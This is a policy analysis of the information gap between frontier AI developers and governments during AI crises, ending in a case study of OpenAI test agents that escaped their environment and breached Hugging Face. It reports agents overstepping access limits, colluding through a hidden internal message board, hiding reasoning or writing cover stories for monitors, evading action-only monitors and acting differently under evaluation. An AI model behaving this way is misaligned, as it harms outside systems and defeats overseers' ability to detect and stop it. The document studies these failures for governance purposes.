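# Information asymmetry between AI developers and governments in a crisis

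## The claim, and what a reader needs to know to judge it

A few private companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models and know things about them that governments do not. This gap troubles regulators and courts in ordinary times, but it could do more damage in an emergency, because ministers might have hours to decide what to do about a system whose records are on a company's servers. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) say that private companies control most of the information about what AI systems can do, how they behave and how they fail, and that governments and international bodies "cannot coordinate responses to threats they cannot see".

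The claim is a small part of that paper, most of which argues that only a crisis is likely to break the deadlock in international AI governance. The sentences on information introduce a set of recommendations and have no case study or footnote of their own. They make a weaker claim, that missing information can hinder a response, which hardly anyone would deny. They also make a stronger one, that governments cannot coordinate at all against what they cannot see, and whether that is true depends on what "see" means. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Everyone could see the damage, but not who had caused it. A blackout caused by an AI system would be just as visible, but officials might not know which model caused it, whether that model was still running, or what else it had reached.

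### Information asymmetry

An information asymmetry exists when one party to a decision knows relevant facts that the other does not. The standard example is the used car market, which the economist George Akerlof described in a 1970 paper. Sellers know which cars have defects but buyers cannot tell, so buyers offer only an average price and owners of good cars stop selling. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI, where a regulator cannot observe the data on which a company trained its model. Product recalls are a closer parallel for a crisis. Chris Parker of the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business draws this parallel in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026), explaining that a manufacturer sometimes finds a defect that neither customers nor regulators could have found.

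Information asymmetry is a different problem from ignorance that everyone shares. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by scientists from many countries, lists information asymmetries as one of four obstacles to managing AI risk, alongside gaps in scientific understanding, market failures and weak institutions. Developers cannot always predict what a new model will do, and no reporting rule can make them disclose what they don't know. But they do know what data they used, what safety problems came up during development and how the model scored on internal tests. They also have internal-only models, which they use or test but have not released, and some of these are more capable than any model the public can use.

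The Chatham House claim covers three separate kinds of knowledge: capabilities, behaviours and failures. A capability is something a model can do if allowed to. Anthropic discovered that its model Mythos could find zero-day vulnerabilities, which are security flaws unknown to the software's makers, in every major operating system and web browser. The company had not set out to build that ability. *AI Companies Aren’t Evil. But They Are Reckless* (2026), an opinion essay in Persuasion, asserts that no regulator had advance notice.

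A behaviour is something a model tends to do, which researchers also call a "propensity". Anthropic told the US State Department that a test model had submitted 19 visa applications through a public web form in August 2026 and one more in May, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays reporting by Anadolu and Axios. Models were already known to be able to fill in forms, so the news is that this one did so on a live government website.

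Knowing about a failure means knowing that a safeguard or limit did not hold, and when, how and with what result. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing a test of their hacking skills had got past the restrictions on their internet access and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The evidence for such details is mostly in logs and other operational traces, which *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes as the primary source on how a system behaves in practice. The companies that build or run the system hold these records. A government could in principle learn of a capability months before anyone misuses it, but it can learn of a failure only afterwards, when the information may be useful only very briefly.

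### The actors

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable models and hold the information at issue. AI security institutes are government bodies that test advanced models. The UK has the AI Security Institute, and the US has a centre that changed its name from CAISI to CAISSI in 2026 because the administration now uses "super intelligence" for what others call AI. NIST's official page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, describes its tasks as evaluating risks to national security and making voluntary agreements with developers.

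The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to request documents, access models, require corrective measures and fine providers up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

National cyber agencies, such as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, help contain attacks on computer systems, whether or not AI is involved. Cabinets and their crisis staffs make the decisions when a problem is too big for any single ministry. International bodies such as the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, bring governments together and draft common standards. Most of these bodies cannot compel a state or a company to do anything.

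### From incident to crisis

An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside the limits its operator set. A near-miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* uses a narrower definition, reserving "AI incident" for events that lead to actual harm, for example to health, critical infrastructure, property or the environment, and using "AI hazard" for potential harm. The State Department processed none of the model's visa applications, so they would probably count as a hazard at most under the OECD definition, and a duty to report only OECD-defined incidents might not cover them.

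An AI crisis is an incident or series of incidents too large or too fast for the developer and ordinary agencies to handle, so senior officials must decide what to do. Existing doctrine for other emergencies uses a similar threshold. The UK government's *The Little Amber Book* (2025) covers crises "which require co-ordinated action across government". Civil Service World's *Crisis response handbook update sets out more prominent role for Cabinet Office* explains that the Cabinet Office leads the response to the most serious crises, whose consequences cascade from one system to the next, and runs the central briefing rooms known as COBR.

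Whether officials treat an event as a crisis depends on more than the damage it does. Wilkinson and colleagues stress framing, because the same event can look like an isolated failure or like a shared threat that justifies exceptional measures. Someone senior has to judge which it is from the information available. A gap in information can therefore do harm before any response begins, by leaving officials unaware that they face a crisis.

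The Chatham House paper's examples of AI crises are financial markets frozen by cascading AI failures, autonomous weapons that cross agreed "red lines", and model failures that reveal how little control people had. NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*, which summarises an Axios report, says AI company executives are also privately planning for events such as a cyberattack that cuts off electricity, water or banking, or a swarm of agents (AI models set up to act on computers over many steps) that escapes from an internal test. Several industry insiders thought a major incident was possible within six to twelve months.

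The Hugging Face intrusion was an escape of roughly this sort, on a much smaller scale, and Hugging Face detected and stopped it. Applying evidence from events of that size to a crisis requires some extrapolation. A company that takes weeks to report a minor breach might call a minister within the hour about a blackout, or its staff might be too busy dealing with the blackout to call anyone.

### The claim in four steps

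As Chatham House words it, the claim is hard to test, because several things have to be true at once. It comes apart into four steps:

1. The decisive facts arise inside companies.
2. Those facts reach governments late or not at all.
3. A coordinated response needs those facts.
4. The gap therefore makes the response slower or worse than it would otherwise have been.

The claim that the decisive facts arise inside companies is easiest to defend for models used only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators cannot independently determine which of these systems exist, what they can do or how the company uses them. The claim is harder to defend once a system is outside the company, because a victim or a cyber agency may notice the problem first.

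*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if governments lack visibility into AI development, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that a regulator needs facts such as the computing power used in training and the system's capabilities to show that a law applies to an internal system, but cannot compel a company to disclose them until it has shown that the law applies. The warning is about what could happen, and a dated record of actual incidents can show whether information really does reach governments late.

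Whether governments need the facts depends on what "coordinated" means. Here it means that several bodies act and each one's measure depends on what the others do. If an AI agent is copying itself between data centres, one country gains little by shutting down its own when the agent can move to a neighbouring country's. Each government therefore wants to know that its neighbours have the same warning and will act on it. The warning is common knowledge if every government has it, knows that the others have it, and so on. Sending each government a private message is not enough to establish this. Governments also need attribution, which means establishing which system caused the event and whose it was.

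The plan for a US-China channel on AI incidents, which followed the two presidents' summit in September 2026, shows how governments depend on companies for information. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for telling each other. Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that leading AI companies in the two countries do not currently provide the information such a channel would carry.

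WannaCry is a partial counterexample. An independent researcher halted its spread on the first evening by buying an internet domain name, well before the attack was formally attributed to a group linked to North Korea. But by then some British hospital trusts had shut down their own systems as a precaution, because central advice had not come early enough. People can therefore act without the decisive facts, but their measures are less targeted. The third step looks stronger for targeted measures, such as disabling one model, than for general ones, such as shutting down whole systems.

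The last step requires comparing the actual response with the one better-informed ministers would have made, which nobody can observe. The nearest substitutes are cases in which one body knew earlier than another, simulated crises, and experience from other fields, but in each of these something besides information may have differed.

### The rival explanation

Even if companies hold the facts and release them late, the government response might have failed anyway. The rival explanation is that governments respond badly because they lack the legal authority to act, the skill to understand what is happening, or the political will to accept the consequences of acting. Much of the material for this view comes from Chatham House's own paper, which names four factors that decide whether a crisis produces effective governance: how leaders frame the event, whether someone has legitimate authority,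 whether channels for joint action already exist, and whether the main players' incentives align. Information is not on the list, although the paper later attributes the response to the 2008 financial crisis partly to "epistemic clarity", a shared understanding of what had gone wrong. The four factors are meant to explain lasting reform after a crisis rather than a fast response during one.

COVID-19 is the paper's main cautionary case. The World Health Organization publicly declared an emergency in January 2020, but governments did not coordinate their responses, which ranged from Sweden's voluntary measures to China's "zero-COVID" restrictions. The case is not clear evidence for the rival explanation, because disputes over the virus's origin and widespread false information also played a part.

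Governments' shortages of AI skill and money are easy to document. According to Chatham House, regulators mostly lack the computing power to evaluate frontier models themselves and cannot hire enough technical staff to match the industry. Lee and Hedlin put CAISSI's annual budget at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for the UK institute.

The two explanations make different predictions. If missing information is the main obstacle, governments that learn early should respond better than those that learn late, whereas early notice should change little if the main obstacle is a lack of authority, skill or will. In practice the explanations overlap, because a lack of authority or skill can leave a government uninformed. It may have no legal power to demand a company's logs, or it may receive a technical warning that nobody in the ministry can understand.

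### Three delays

A government can learn of an AI incident late because of three kinds of delay, each with a different remedy. Detection delay is the time between an event and the developer recognising it. Notification delay is the time from that recognition to the developer's message to a government. Uptake delay is the time from the message's arrival until someone with power to act knows of it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* describes a 2026 case with all three delays, in which an OpenAI agent got into an Australian health statistics portal in June, OpenAI identified the breach in August, and it told the government by e-mailing a public mailbox on 10 September. Better monitoring inside the company would shorten the first delay, a legal deadline the second, and a staffed emergency contact the third.

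Public health already measures outbreaks this way. Under the "7-1-7" target, which dates from July 2021, a health system should detect a suspected outbreak within 7 days of its emergence, notify the authorities within 1 day of detection, and complete early response actions within 7 days of notification (*Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics*). When *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* applied the target to past events in five countries, the medians were 6, 0 and 8 days. Although these medians were within or close to the targets, only a minority of events met all three, and bottlenecks were most common at the local level, including individual health facilities, which a single figure for total delay would not have shown.

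The public-health scheme includes the response as its final interval. Uptake delay ends earlier, when a decision-maker learns the information, which helps distinguish a lack of information from a failure to act on what is known.

The definitions don't draw a clear boundary between detection and notification, because "recognises" can mean a first suspicion or a finished investigation. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said that the company contacts an affected organisation once it is confident that it has identified an incident. Weeks spent becoming confident could count towards either delay, and a company with a high standard of confidence will seem slow to detect and quick to notify. The developer's delays also don't always determine when a government finds out, since a victim that spots the intrusion first can raise the alarm itself.

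## What developers can see, and what governments can check for themselves

A developer trains and tests its models, runs them on computers it owns or rents, and keeps records of much of what they do. Six kinds of information would matter most in a crisis: the models used only inside the company, test results, logs of training and of agents' actions, data on how customers use the models, safeguard failures, and breaches of the company's security.

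Governments can demand some of this by law but need the company's agreement to get the rest. The table shows the position in late 2026. It leaves out subpoenas, search warrants and other general investigative powers. Investigators can use these to obtain most company records, but only once they have a case and know roughly what to ask for.

| Information | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
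|---|---|---|---|
| Internal-only models | By agreement | Mostly not at all until the model goes on the EU market | By agreement |
| Test results | By agreement; California law requires some summaries | By law, for models on the EU market | By agreement |
| Training and agent logs | By agreement | By law in part, for models on the EU market | By agreement |
| Usage data | By agreement | By law in part, for models on the EU market | By agreement |
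| Safeguard failures | By agreement, except for some serious incidents under state law | By law if serious, for the most capable models on the EU market | By agreement |
| Security breaches | By law in some cases, such as theft of personal data | By law in some cases, such as theft of personal data | By law in some cases, such as theft of personal data |

The EU has the strongest formal powers, but the AI Act applies to models that companies place on the EU market and exempts research, testing and development before that point. It is also unclear whether the AI Office's power to request documents covers the raw logs of a company's own agents.

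In the US, federal agencies depend almost entirely on voluntary agreements. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a partial exception. It requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The developers write these summaries themselves, and the summaries contain much less information than logs would.

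The UK AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand a model or a document. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluations, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The institute is drafting industry standards on monitoring and on openness about automated research, but Inc. Russia reports that these will be voluntary too.

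Even basic facts about a company's defences can be hard to get. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report from early December that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3 on a five-level security scale from the Rand Corporation, an American research institute. The report relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it. A minister deciding whether a foreign state could have stolen a dangerous model would want a source other than a press report for that rating.

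### Facts that a company knows, has not read, or cannot know

A company does not know everything in its own records, and some facts about its models are not in any record. The table leaves this out and shows information only as something a company hands over or keeps.

In the simplest case, the company's staff know a fact that the government doesn't. In August 2026, OpenAI told Axios that it was slowing the release of its upcoming model, Astra, because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities (background in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Until OpenAI told someone outside the company, this was an information asymmetry in the strict sense. A reporting duty can address such cases because someone at the company knows the fact and can report it.

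Other facts are in logs that nobody has read. OpenAI presumably had the evidence about the Australian health portal on its servers from June until August without knowing it. The Hugging Face intrusion may have been similar. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, days before OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. However, the order of the announcements does not show when OpenAI's staff first looked at the relevant logs.

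A reporting duty that begins when the company becomes aware of an event does not cover events recorded only in unread logs. A duty to keep and search logs would cover them, as would a right for outsiders to search the logs. The later log reviews at OpenAI and Anthropic were voluntary searches of this kind. Until someone reads the logs, neither the company nor the government knows what they contain, but only the company can read them whenever it chooses.

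The problem will probably grow as companies hand more of their work to agents. In a letter to Burnham of 29 November, the AI Security Institute (2026) considered what happens when AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check. According to Inc. Russia's summary, companies would then have to rely on other AI systems to do the checking, and any errors those systems missed could affect the next generation of models.

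There are also facts that nobody knows, because no log contains them or because nobody can interpret the logs. An important example is why an agent did what it did. Developers have relied heavily on a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning text it writes before it acts. A second model, called a monitor, reads this text, the record of the agent's actions, or both, and flags anything suspicious. Monitoring the text works only if it reflects the reasoning that drives the model's actions.

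In May 2026 the UK institute published *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), which forecast that this kind of oversight would erode. The report drew on 25 interviews with experts at developers, in government and elsewhere. The institute then tracked the relevant properties in its own pre-release tests of new models. On 2 December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these properties are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

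The AI Security Institute's accompanying article, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), reports that recent models more often solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning text shows when asked to do so. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute does not think other methods can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

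OpenAI's researchers expect models to keep getting harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models that predict text better in their initial training can also do more reasoning without writing it down. Later training by trial and error can make models better at controlling what they write. The researchers hold this expectation even though they consider measures of these two abilities imperfect stand-ins for how easily a monitor would catch a model.

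Giving a monitor more of a model's text to read does not always help it catch violations. In one simulation, a newer OpenAI model monitoring an older one missed 19 percent of the records in which the older model had broken the rules. The monitor missed 51 percent when it was given the older model's full reasoning as well as its actions, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). OpenAI did not disclose how many records the comparison covered or explain why the monitor did worse, so the exact figures deserve little weight. In other experiments, the reasoning text revealed problems that a monitor of actions alone had missed.

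No reporting duty can give governments facts of this last kind. After a serious incident, a fully cooperative company might know which model acted and what it did, but could only guess why, or whether copies of the same model elsewhere would do the same. A well-equipped institute may know nearly as much as the company about these questions; the December findings, for example, came from a government body.

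### Why internal use widens the gap

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 paper from the research organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues define "internal deployment" as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expected internal deployment to grow because a model that can do the work of researchers, an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers, is worth a great deal inside the company, and because a company that gets ahead this way can use its lead to get further ahead. Companies might also release less to keep that advantage, and might never release some systems.

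A released model has many users, and outside researchers and journalists look for its faults. Only the company's staff use an internal-only model, and if it misbehaves without affecting anyone outside, there is no outside victim to report it. Stix and colleagues add that the internal version of a system may have fewer safeguards and more permissions than the public one, so outsiders cannot confidently infer its risks from the public version. The risks also depend on the work the company gives the model. An undetected fault in a customer-service bot mostly affects that bot's own work, but a fault in a system that helps build the next model may spread to that model.

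Much of the law applies only when a company releases a model. However, Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the US and the EU and found that in most cases "deploy" could cover more than a public or commercial release. Some definitions explicitly included internal use. A regulator could try to apply this broader meaning to an unreleased system if it knew the system existed. The paper recommends that companies give selected government agencies a document on a system's capabilities, tests and safety measures before using the system internally.

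In 2025 this was mostly a forecast, and the paper conceded there was no public evidence on how carefully companies treated their internal systems. More evidence came in August 2026, when Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" that was noticeably better than its other models at many internal tasks. Its staff used Model 2 and another model, Mythos 5, "heavily" for coding, agentic work and producing data, and the company had no plans to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release.

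According to the UK institute's letter, Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, on 26 percent of Anthropic's research tasks in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Inc. Russia notes that much of the letter's data came from the developers' own internal estimates. The institute could report these figures because companies had shared them, and it had limited ability to check them. It also warned that companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before release, so governments risk learning late what AI can do.

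On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that more than two dozen sources said Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely (Mills, 2026). The sources described the models as difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. They said the most advanced models had sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely, or had written a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. People at the companies also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

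An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company has adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that Anthropic's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models, that it may slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to allow for more security.

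The sources are anonymous and the report has no test results, so it is hard to tell how bad the control problems are. But neither reply disputed that the stronger models exist. If the companies kept their best models to themselves, the public would be safer from misuse of those models, but governments would lose the outside testing that now mostly happens at release.

### Money, computing power and staff

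Wilkinson and colleagues illustrate the resource gap by citing $110 billion of private AI investment in the US and $98 billion of expected AI investment in China in 2025. The American figure is more than 7,000 times CAISI's $15 million budget and more than 1,200 times the UK institute's. These ratios overstate the problem because the investment total covers the whole industry, including many companies that have never trained a frontier model, and because testing a model costs far less than building one.

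The US government can also do more than CAISI's budget suggests, because the much larger National Security Agency (NSA) now runs its own classified tests. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls the UK's AI Security Institute the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, so nearly every other government must manage with less or rely on others' results. With its funding, the institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years or so, in areas that include cyber, chemistry and biology, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

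The difference in staff and computing power between developers and governments increasingly comes from AI agents, which a head count would miss. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the institute's letter, the average OpenAI researcher now directs agents that do the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of 2026. At OpenAI's customer prices, these agents would have cost about twice as much in September as the researchers' pay, excluding their shares in the company. A government tester can also use agents, but has to pay for them and normally has access only to released ones.

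### Testing before release

Pre-release testing is the main way a government can examine a frontier model itself instead of reading the developer's account. In the UK this testing is voluntary, so the developer decides whether to submit a model. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the UK institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release but did not receive Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of US organisations.

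If the developer agrees, the institute gets access to the model for a period the two sides negotiate, as no law sets a minimum. The institute's researchers give the model tasks in areas such as hacking or biology and try to get around its safeguards. They may also receive its full reasoning text, sometimes with conditions. OpenAI temporarily asked the institute to process this text only with OpenAI's own models. According to Exame, the institute said this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. One worry was that models from the same family may share blind spots, so an OpenAI monitor could miss the very mistakes an OpenAI agent makes.

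The institute shares its findings with the developer, which can use them to strengthen its safeguards. The developer still decides whether to release the model. The institute can continue testing after release, using the model much as any customer would. It also works with the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies, according to a UK government factsheet.

The institute cannot test a model that the company does not offer, and it has no right to the logs of the company's own agents. A few weeks of tests will not reproduce months of use by thousands of employees with access to internal systems. Models also behave differently when they suspect a test. In one OpenAI study of six models, the models wrote that they might be under evaluation in 57 to 83.7 percent of attempts at a particular test, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 percent of the real coding sessions examined, according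 to Exame. A model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being watched could pass every test an institute gives it. Tests are therefore better evidence of a model's capabilities than of its behaviour, and they can reveal a failure only if it happens during the test.

UK access also depended on Washington. In September 2026 it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK institute until the US government had reviewed them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies", according to Mint. The administration then reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which summarises a Telegraph report of 11 October. For a while, the world's best-funded testing body stood to lose early access to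 American models through a decision on which neither it nor the developers had the final say.

### The US order of June 2026 and the withdrawal of two models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up pre-release testing in the United States. First, the NSA runs a classified benchmark that tests a model's cyber capabilities (Ropes & Gray, 2026). Officials use the results to set a threshold, and a model above it is a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", and may work with the government to choose those partners (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*).

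News reports often describe this as 30 days before release. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the general public usually gets a model only after the partners have had it, so the delay before public release can be longer. The window may not help at all with internal-only models, because it counts back from a release date and a model the company never intends to release doesn't have one. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so it omits, for example, a model's tendency to deceive its monitors.

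The order states explicitly that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. Just Security adds that the order could hardly have authorised either, because it cites no existing law that would allow compulsory review, and courts would quickly block any attempt to impose it without a statutory basis.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department nonetheless used export controls, which are rules on supplying sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes a "chaotic" ban on foreigners' use of Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The models became unavailable to everyone, possibly because an online service cannot easily establish every user's nationality. They returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI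 Model Licensing System* (2026).

Little is publicly known about the information behind the decision. Officials may have run their own tests, learned something from Anthropic, or acted on a warning from someone else. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result an arbitrary system that acts only after the fact. It also raises the suspicion that officials were not seriously alarmed by the model and that the ban continued a long feud over Anthropic's conditions for military use of Claude, but this is a guess about motives. Without the evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the government had found a real danger that the company had missed, had misread a harmless result, or was retaliating against Anthropic.

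Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. RANE (2026) reports that the company objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default" but called it the best way to get the models to more people. Lee (2026) argues in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that this showed the government had not singled Anthropic out.

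These episodes complicate the rival explanation that governments respond badly because they lack authority. The US government had no licensing law, yet it stopped the sale of two models and used pressure to restrict the release of others. Its improvised authority was effective, at least over products that were on sale or about to be. It is less clear whether the government could use export controls against a model that exists only on a company's own servers.

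The administration reportedly finished the details of the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish them, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that officials were still refusing to release information about it. It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, because a developer could train a model to do well on them. That reason does not obviously apply to which companies take part, whether the framework covers internal-only models, or what happens when a model does badly. While these details stay secret, neither Congress nor an allied government can judge how much the administration would know at the start of a crisis.

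### Do governments see more than critics say?

There is a respectable case that developers voluntarily tell governments about important findings from their models. The best evidence came in December 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and had worked closely with it since, including on what to disclose and when. The government therefore had knowledge of great importance for national security well before the public did, even though no law compelled the companies to hand over the models.

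The UK also has good access. Its institute tests models before release, receives data from OpenAI and Anthropic, and experienced a failure first-hand when one of the recent incidents happened during its own testing. Its warnings also reach the top of government. The institute wrote to Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, although it was "highly uncertain", and he quoted this conclusion to a parliamentary committee on 30 November (CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Two days earlier, he had asked the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind what they were seeing in their own research.

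A prime minister who can reach those two on a Saturday still relies on what they choose to tell him. The cryptography case has a similar limit, because the flaw was unusually easy to disclose. It lay in mathematics that everyone uses, so reporting it did not embarrass either company, and both needed the government's help to get the rest of the world to change its systems. A company that discovers that its own agent has broken into a public website has less to gain from telling the government. The joint statement also mentions only the US government. Foreign ministries whose secrets depend on the same mathematics may have heard much later, and the companies are not publishing their exact timelines.

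The US government may also know a good deal that it keeps secret, from NSA tests or intelligence work, so it is hard to say confidently that it is poorly informed. But knowledge that one government keeps secret does little to help several governments coordinate. On the public evidence, the governments with the best access know fairly well what models close to release can do. They know much less about how models behave inside the companies, or about failures the companies have not reported. Most other governments have only what the developers publish and what the US or UK government shares with them.

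Some people in the industry now want to give outsiders more access. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called in early December for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems, Daily Sabah reports. *AI #197*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI has said it will allow at least some form of "embedded" evaluators. Someone working inside a company could in principle examine internal-only models and read logs that its staff had not yet read. Governments would benefit in an emergency only if these evaluators were free to contact them, and a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also set the terms. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, wants access governed by law. In remarks published by LawAI, Arnold called companies' voluntary reports insufficient and asked for greater visibility into internal deployments and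 a power to investigate serious incidents.

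## Recognising an incident when the evidence is split: the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Nine days passed before anyone established whose agents they were. Hugging Face could see the damage and OpenAI had the records of what caused it, but for most of that time neither company connected the two.

Most of the dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. OpenAI has an obvious interest in how people see the incident, but the report includes several facts that embarrass the company, and those are probably reliable.

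### Early signs inside OpenAI

From 12 May, agents in training left notes for one another on an internal software service that OpenAI had not set up for that purpose. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent doing this and other instances of agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI does not say whom the team told.

On 27 June, a Saturday, a security tool flagged unusual activity in the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can break into flawed software. They found that the agents taking the test were using the service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the test run did not need to stop.

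OpenAI does not explain this advice, but the way it runs the test suggests a possible reason. The company switches off some safeguards to find out the most a model can do, so staff would expect signs of hacking from the part of the network where the test runs. An alert that would mean an attack anywhere else might mean only that the test was working.

Late on 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents crashed the service. The next day, responders found that the agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it, told the software's maker about the flaw on 6 July and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. On-call staff had identified the message board eight days earlier, but the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know that it existed or what the agents' messages to one another meant.

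So information asymmetry existed within OpenAI before it existed between OpenAI and any government. The company dealt with the part of the problem its leaders understood, which was vulnerable software. The agents still tended to work together to get around their limits, and within about a day of the restart they had reached the internet by another route.

OpenAI says this kind of behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A security engineer might see a flaw to repair, while a researcher who studies whether models do what people intend might see a model that has learned bad behaviour. The company now plans a single escalation process. Under it, automated monitors that read agents' reasoning should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should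 pause the work.

OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be too optimistic, because the company now knows what behaviour to look for.

The episode makes it hard to say when a company "knows" something, because the answer depends on whose knowledge counts. An on-call engineer at OpenAI recognised an important part of the problem two weeks before the break-in, but the people who could stop a test and tell outsiders did not recognise it until 20 July. Uptake delay can evidently occur inside a company as well as a ministry.

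### What Hugging Face could see

The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the intrusion from start to finish and reached some internal datasets and credentials.

Hugging Face did not know which model powered the agents. It said the model could be a commercial one whose safeguards someone had defeated, or an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run. Either would suggest that a hostile person was directing the agents. In its disclosure, the company did not raise the possibility that a leading developer's own test had gone wrong.

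Hugging Face was unusually well equipped to investigate, and a hospital or a water company would probably have managed much less. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the attack records looked like an attempt to carry out an attack. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later and fuller reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, which Hugging Face based partly on logs that the agents had left on an outside computing service.

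Even this reconstruction showed mainly what the agents did, but the right response also depended on who was running them and why. The police can pursue a criminal, but if the attack comes from a test, the quickest way to end it is for the developer to stop the test. OpenAI's tests continued for six days after the break-in at Hugging Face ended. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal-only model used material that the earlier agents had left behind to break back into OpenAI's systems. If the two companies had compared their evidence on 13 July, OpenAI could have stopped the tests before this happened.

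### How the two investigations met

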